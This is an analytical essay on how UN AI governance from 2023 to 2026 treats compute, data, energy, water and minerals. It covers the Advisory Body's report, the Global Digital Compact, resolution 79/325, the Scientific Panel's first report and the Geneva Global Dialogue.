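This defence explains why the members did not write their own study of mining, but not why they failed to refer to the others. They took their figure on hyperscale data centres from UNCTAD's 2021 report and did not mention the 2024 one. The minerals panel dealt with materials for wind turbines, solar panels and batteries, not chips, although cobalt and rare earths matter for AI too. Someone still had to connect minerals and AI, and the Advisory Body wanted its AI office to be the "glue" between UN initiatives.

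Alondra Nelson, a member of the Advisory Body and a social scientist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, later worked on that connection, helping to organise the 2025 workshop and write its summary. In the summary, Carayannis and colleagues wrote that AI policy and research tend to concentrate on compute, chips and data and obscure the underlying materials. They were describing the field in general, but the description fits the final report well.

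Their summary also suggests a recommendation on minerals would have had limited effect without enforcement. Participants said mining already had plenty of laws, guidelines and certificates, and many early transparency schemes in the Democratic Republic of Congo had largely failed because nobody enforced them. The participants gave more weight to measures such as the International Monetary Fund's threat to suspend a $300 million loan after the government did not disclose a contract. The Advisory Body proposed no comparable pressure for any part of the supply chain.

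Global Partners Digital made the broader complaint that the final report lacked ambition. It compared the report to a "plug-in" for existing arrangements and thought it gave too little weight to common norms. It wanted the UN to build its capacity to monitor risks and harmonise standards before widening access to AI. For the supply chain, this order would mean agreeing on how to measure data centres' energy and water use before paying for new ones.

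The Advisory Body had answered the general criticism in advance. Its consultations had shown that the case for an agency with enforcement powers "has not been made thus far", and that states had little appetite for an expensive new organisation (para. 181). It therefore chose measures that seemed achievable within a year. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who wanted inspectors, but a weak one on energy and water, because an indicator of their use needs no enforcement agency and the members had proposed one nine months earlier.

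An article in Asia Times raised the Advisory Body's membership as a possible problem because, unlike the UN's climate panel, it included prominent industry representatives. The article noted that they could bring better technical knowledge but also a bias towards commercial interests. There is no direct evidence that company members kept energy or water out of the recommendations. The lack of members from mining or electricity supply may have mattered as much.

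### Chips as a point of control

The Advisory Body compared AI with nuclear energy to explain why it was not proposing an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully, and in return they accept inspections. The Advisory Body argued that this works because nuclear energy depends on specific, unevenly distributed materials, and because states control much of what is needed (para. 201). AI, by contrast, is "an amorphous term" with very wide uses, and companies hold much of the capability. The Advisory Body also expected that AI weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, would not be expensive to build or hard to hide.

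Sastry and colleagues had made nearly the opposite case in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (February 2024). They argued that chips give governments a workable way to oversee the most advanced AI, for four reasons. Large clusters are detectable because they contain thousands of chips and draw a lot of power. Chips are excludable because a supplier can refuse to sell them, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm. They are quantifiable, so a regulator can count them and estimate how much computing they provide. Finally, a handful of companies dominate their production.

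On this view, advanced chips are much like the "specific materials that are unevenly distributed" of paragraph 201. The United States had already restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, so at least one government was using them as a point of control. The members also weakened their own argument about cost in a footnote, where they observed that although a given AI system becomes cheaper over time, the most advanced systems, "arguably the most important to control", become more expensive.

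The two arguments are partly about different uses of AI. A group putting a small, existing model into a drone needs few chips, so control over large clusters would not stop it. Sastry and colleagues accepted this limit. They also warned that more efficient algorithms would reduce the computing power needed for a given capability, and that badly designed controls could invade privacy or concentrate power further. Chips are therefore a plausible point of control for training the largest models but a poor one for most uses of AI.

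Sastry and colleagues described three ways governments can use compute: to observe who is developing advanced AI, to influence who gets computing power, and to enforce rules. Recommendations 4 and 5 concern who gets computing power. The Advisory Body listed monitoring and verification among the functions of a possible future agency (para. 209), but did not consider using chips or data centres to carry them out. Standard reporting of electricity use could have helped with monitoring and verification as well as with the climate, since a large, unexplained demand for power is one sign of a large computing cluster.

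## From the Global Digital Compact to the Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue, 2024–2026

UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024, three days after the Advisory Body published its final report. In it, they agreed to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, and asked the Secretary-General for ways to finance AI capacity in developing countries. The Compact and the 2025 resolution that set up the two bodies both mention compute and data, but neither mentions AI's energy use, its water use or the minerals in its hardware. These subjects reappeared in July 2026 in the new panel's first report.

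### The Compact on compute, data and natural resources

The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* is an annex to the Pact for the Future, the main agreement of the September 2024 summit. States had negotiated it for months before the final report came out, so the themes they share may come more from the interim report or from governments' own concerns. The Compact's AI section mentions the Advisory Body only once, where states asked Guterres to take into account the Body's recommendations on a global fund.

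The Compact's AI section mentions compute three times. States encouraged partnerships to increase access to "open training data and compute". They promised to use existing UN mechanisms to "build capacity in high-performance computing and related skills in developing countries", and to promote cooperation on "affordable compute resources" and representative datasets. They set no amount or deadline for any of the three. One of the Compact's principles calls for "tackling existing concentrations of technological capacity and market power", but states agreed on no measure aimed at chips or cloud services.

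States made their main commitment on natural resources in the part of the Compact on internet connectivity. They committed to promote sustainability across the life cycle of digital technologies by 2030, including measures "to conserve and sustainably use natural resources". They linked this commitment to the Sustainable Development Goals on clean water and clean energy, among others, which implies that it covers water and energy. The AI section has a single clause on the environment, about addressing the "potential negative impacts of emerging digital technologies". States also called on standards organisations to develop AI standards that uphold sustainability, which is the closest they came to the energy and water indicators that the Advisory Body had suggested in 2023.

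In the Global Digital Compact, states set no indicator for the resources that digital infrastructure consumes, although they were willing to measure other things. The list of connectivity commitments begins with "targets, indicators and metrics" for affordable internet access, and elsewhere states aimed to increase the data for tracking the Sustainable Development Goals by half.

The term "natural resources" in the Compact could include minerals. States also promised to "maintain stable and resilient supply chains of global digital products and services", but this reads as a promise to keep goods moving and does not mention how mines or refineries operate. The Compact lists 11 stages in a technology's life cycle, from "pre-design" to "decommissioning", but omits mining and manufacturing.

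A passage on human rights in the Compact could do more for people who work in mines or label data. In it, states made a non-binding call for companies to apply the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, as Kaye and Derechos Digitales had recommended to the Advisory Body. The Guiding Principles cover harm caused by suppliers, so an AI company that followed them would have to examine its supply chain well beyond the Compact's 11 stages.

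### Negotiating the resolution

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the terms of reference for the two bodies. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) summarised the first consultations, held in January and February, and named none of the five inputs (compute, data, energy, water and minerals). It envisaged a fairly active panel that would give early warnings about new technology and "initiate targeted research on capacity-building gaps".

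The two countries issued a first full draft on 19 March, according to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, a news item from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. The International Chamber of Commerce's response to this draft (ICC, 2025) quoted a clause under which the panel would identify "capacity building gaps and model biases". The method of choosing members then changed more than once. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes a May version in which states would nominate half of a 20-member appointment committee and the Secretary-General would appoint the other half. States later dropped the committee and let the Secretary-General recommend all the panel's members.

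The next version came out on 4 June with fewer details, as CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* noted. This draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), listed "capacity gaps" as one of the topics for the dialogue but did not mention computing or open data. The third revision, dated 24 June, extended the item on capacity gaps to high-performance computing in developing countries and added a new topic, "open-source software, open data, and open AI models".

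The passage on computing repeats the Compact almost word for word, so states were restoring language they had already accepted. The drafts do not show who asked for it. States did not restore the Compact's language on natural resources or AI's environmental effects. The elements paper, the June and July drafts and the final resolution do not mention energy, water or minerals, so negotiators had no such wording to remove in the last two months.

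States also weakened the dialogue's intended outcome. The third revision provided for a separate resolution on AI governance. The fourth, of 17 July, replaced this with a negotiated declaration. The final version requires only consultations to agree on "common understandings on priority areas". Compute stayed on the agenda, but the dialogue became less likely to end in a commitment.

### What resolution 79/325 says

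The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both may cover only non-military AI.

The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest; the 4 June draft had only encouraged this. The members write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and may add thematic briefs.

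"Impacts" is broad enough to include a data centre's water use or pollution from a mine. But the Scientific Panel's job is "synthesizing and analysing existing research", so it depends on what others have measured and cannot require companies to publish their consumption. In 2023, the Advisory Body wanted its scientific body to help set standards for measuring environmental impacts, but the resolution includes no part of that idea.

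The Global Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days. The resolution lists seven topics:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- capacity gaps, including high-performance computing
- AI's "social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications"
- compatibility between different governance approaches
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

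The third topic would be the natural place for energy and water, but its six adjectives do not include "environmental". The list is not exhaustive, so governments can still raise the subject, though nobody has asked the meeting to discuss it.

| Input | Global Digital Compact (2024) | Resolution 79/325 (2025) | Scientific Panel's first report (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Named | Named | Named, with figures |
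| Data | Named | Named, as "open data" | Named, with figures on languages |
| Energy | Implied | Absent | Named, no figures |
| Water | Implied | Absent | Named, no figures |
| Minerals | Implied at most | Absent | Named, no figures |
| Data-labelling labour | Absent | Absent | Named as a step in the supply chain |

### The vote on the Scientific Panel's members

The consensus of August 2025 ended on 12 February 2026, when the United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing the Scientific Panel's 40 members. The General Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2 (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The US representative called the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".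 Ukraine supported the Scientific Panel but objected to the Russian expert's links with state institutions.

Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, asked for frameworks that would guarantee developing countries a fair part in AI governance. China wanted capacity-building to be a "core issue" in the Scientific Panel's work. In the UN's account of the meeting, no delegation mentions energy, water or minerals.

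The American objection matters most for compute. According to the Scientific Panel's later figures, three quarters of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters is in the United States. A UN scheme to share computing power would probably have to rely on American companies, whose government thinks the UN should stay out of the subject.

On the website of the UN's information centre in Washington, Minkara describes the Scientific Panel as the "direct product" of an Advisory Body recommendation. The Panel does closely resemble what the Advisory Body proposed, a group of 30 to 50 experts with an annual report. But the resolution cites the Compact, not the Advisory Body, as its basis, and states had largely settled the Compact before the recommendation came out.

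### The Scientific Panel on compute and data

The members chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, as co-chairs. They wrote their Preliminary Report in about three months. They released it on 1 July 2026, ahead of a first comprehensive report, according to IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026).

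The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) had much better evidence on compute than the Advisory Body, which had relied on a ranking of supercomputers that leaves out many companies' AI clusters. The Panel used data on the 500 largest known AI clusters, both public and private. In 2025 the United States had 75 per cent of these clusters' computing power, China 15 per cent and the rest of the world 10 per cent. The Panel also explained where the bottlenecks are, which the Advisory Body had not done. At several steps in the chain, a single company has at least 80 per cent of the world market. The Panel's examples are ASML, TSMC and, for AI chip design, Nvidia.

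The Preliminary Report also goes further than the Advisory Body on the political consequences. In a 2024 critique, Timcke objected that the Advisory Body neglected control over infrastructure. The Scientific Panel wrote that countries increasingly need compute within their own borders for "autonomy, leverage and national security", and that wider access would reduce the "coercive power of withdrawing compute support". Local data centres would not remove that power entirely, because their owners would still need to buy replacement chips from the same few suppliers.

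The members' discussion of data concentrated on language. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but AI developers train and test their models on a small fraction of them. Over 1,000 more have the digital and social foundations for inclusion but are not yet served. These gaps can cause serious errors. Machine translation into Tigrinya, spoken in Eritrea and Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The members also noted that good human-labelled data is becoming scarce and that developers are turning to synthetic data generated by other AI models. They did not discuss the pay or conditions of the people who label data.

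### Energy, water and minerals return without figures

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covered the environment in one bullet point in its findings and two in its list of evidence gaps. It found that AI's environmental impacts "are growing significantly" and named energy and water consumption, greenhouse gas emissions, electronic waste and pressure on critical minerals. The global South bears a disproportionate share of the harm. More efficient models may not help much because of rebound effects, in which lower costs lead people to use AI more. The panel called the geopolitics of critical mineral supply chains "underexamined" but did not name a mineral or a producing country.

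Like the Advisory Body, they treated electricity as something that AI developers and poor countries lack. They listed reliable energy among the conditions for attracting private investment in data centres, and expected a "double shortage" of energy and high-quality data to slow AI progress generally.

The list of evidence gaps includes a separate entry on the global AI supply chain, which the members described as running from raw-material extraction through chip manufacturing, data annotation and model training to hardware disposal. Neither the Advisory Body's reports nor the Compact had set out the whole chain in this way. The members ended the entry by asking for further investigation.

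The lack of figures is hard to excuse for energy and water, because UNU-INWEH had published its estimates a month earlier. Turnbull-McRae (2026) discussed them in early June in *UN report warns AI could soon use 3% of world's electricity*. A global percentage does not show where supplies are strained. The Consumers' Association of Penang's *AI is Threatening Natural Resources for Billions, UN Scientists Warn* quotes a warning that the world will not simply run out of water or electricity, but that badly planned data centres could strain supplies "in specific places". The Scientific Panel could have used the estimates with that caveat.

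Its stronger point is that standardized "measurement and reporting across the full AI life cycle remain lacking". The UN Environment Assembly, the UN's main forum for environmental policy, took up the environmental sustainability of AI in December 2025, but there was still no common standard by July 2026. The Scientific Panel plans a thematic brief on AI and the environment.

Guterres made the most specific request in late June 2026, when he proposed an AI Environmental Transparency Initiative at London Climate Action Week. Common Dreams, a US news site, quoted his call for every major AI company to disclose its "carbon, water, and land footprints" and to run all its data centres on renewable energy by 2030. In 2023 the Advisory Body had not asked companies to report anything.

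A company could meet the renewable energy target with bioenergy, which has large water and land footprints, but disclosing all three footprints would also make this visible. Disclosure is voluntary, however, and the call does not cover minerals. Without a common method, companies could also count their water use differently. Some could leave out the water that power stations use, for example.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

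El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Before the event, Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* listed "bridging AI divides through capacity-building and digital access" as one of the four themes. CADE lists capacity and infrastructure among the recurring subjects of the co-chairs' summary, along with human rights, child protection and international cooperation.

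Press accounts are similar. In Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), Guterres asks for greater access for the billions of people AI has not reached and priority for children's safety. The article does not mention energy, water or minerals, but a short news report is weak evidence of what 163 delegations discussed in two days.

At the presentation of the Preliminary Report, Haitao Song, a Chinese member of the Scientific Panel, said that the uneven distribution of AI infrastructure and advanced models leaves developing countries less able to assess the technology, audit its safety and help set standards. Song saw open-source AI as a way for these countries to adapt models to local needs, and praised China's capacity-building work through the UN. This account comes from a Chinese-language report for Xinhua, China's state news agency,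 by 王 and 陈 (2026), *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*.

The European Union was more direct about resources. Its diplomatic service, the EEAS, published a statement titled *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* for the UN technology conference held alongside the Global Dialogue. In it, the EU pointed out that the technology that models climate solutions "also consumes increasing quantities of energy and water". It also complained that generative AI uses the work of artists and journalists without paying them adequately.

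The second Global Dialogue will meet in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must seek the "common understandings" on priority areas, which will feed into a review of the Compact in the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027. States may decide during that review whether to continue the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.

### The fund, the network and the data framework

The global fund for AI was still a proposal in July 2026. In the Compact, states had asked Guterres to submit "innovative voluntary financing options" to the General Assembly session that ended in September 2025, but they did not promise any money. The resolution provided no new money either. It requires the UN Secretariat to support the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue from existing resources, supplemented by voluntary contributions.

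The Preliminary Report mentions the fund in half a sentence, as one kind of financing that "may help". On the day of its release, Guterres promised proposals "soon" to help countries build capacity. In its statement *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, demanded "financing & measurable progress" on commitments that states had already made.

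The Scientific Panel reported that the capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle was projected to rise from roughly $150 billion in 2023 to $770 billion in 2026. The Advisory Body had wanted up to $1 billion a year for the fund, about 0.13 per cent of the 2026 figure.

Neither the Compact nor the resolution set up the capacity development network. States chose to work through "existing United Nations and multi-stakeholder mechanisms", and the resolution encouraged UN agencies to offer "tailored assistance" within their current budgets. This avoids duplication but does not provide the regional computing centres that were the network's main purpose. The Scientific Panel returned to the idea of pooling resources, suggesting that coalitions of countries may have to share data, capital, compute, energy and talent to develop AI at all. It also mentioned computing credits for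 local developers, which would be quicker to arrange but would leave those developers dependent on foreign cloud companies.

The closest thing to a successor to the Advisory Body's data framework is a working group on data governance. In the Compact, states asked the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development to set up the group, and encouraged the group to report by the General Assembly session that opened in September 2026. The Advisory Body had instead suggested the UN Commission on International Trade Law and a narrower subject, the data that developers use to train AI. The working group covers all data governance "as relevant for development", so training data is only one topic alongside others such as official statistics, privacy and cross-border trade. But the group may also consider "sharing the benefits of data", which could include the payments to creators that the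 EU called for in Geneva.
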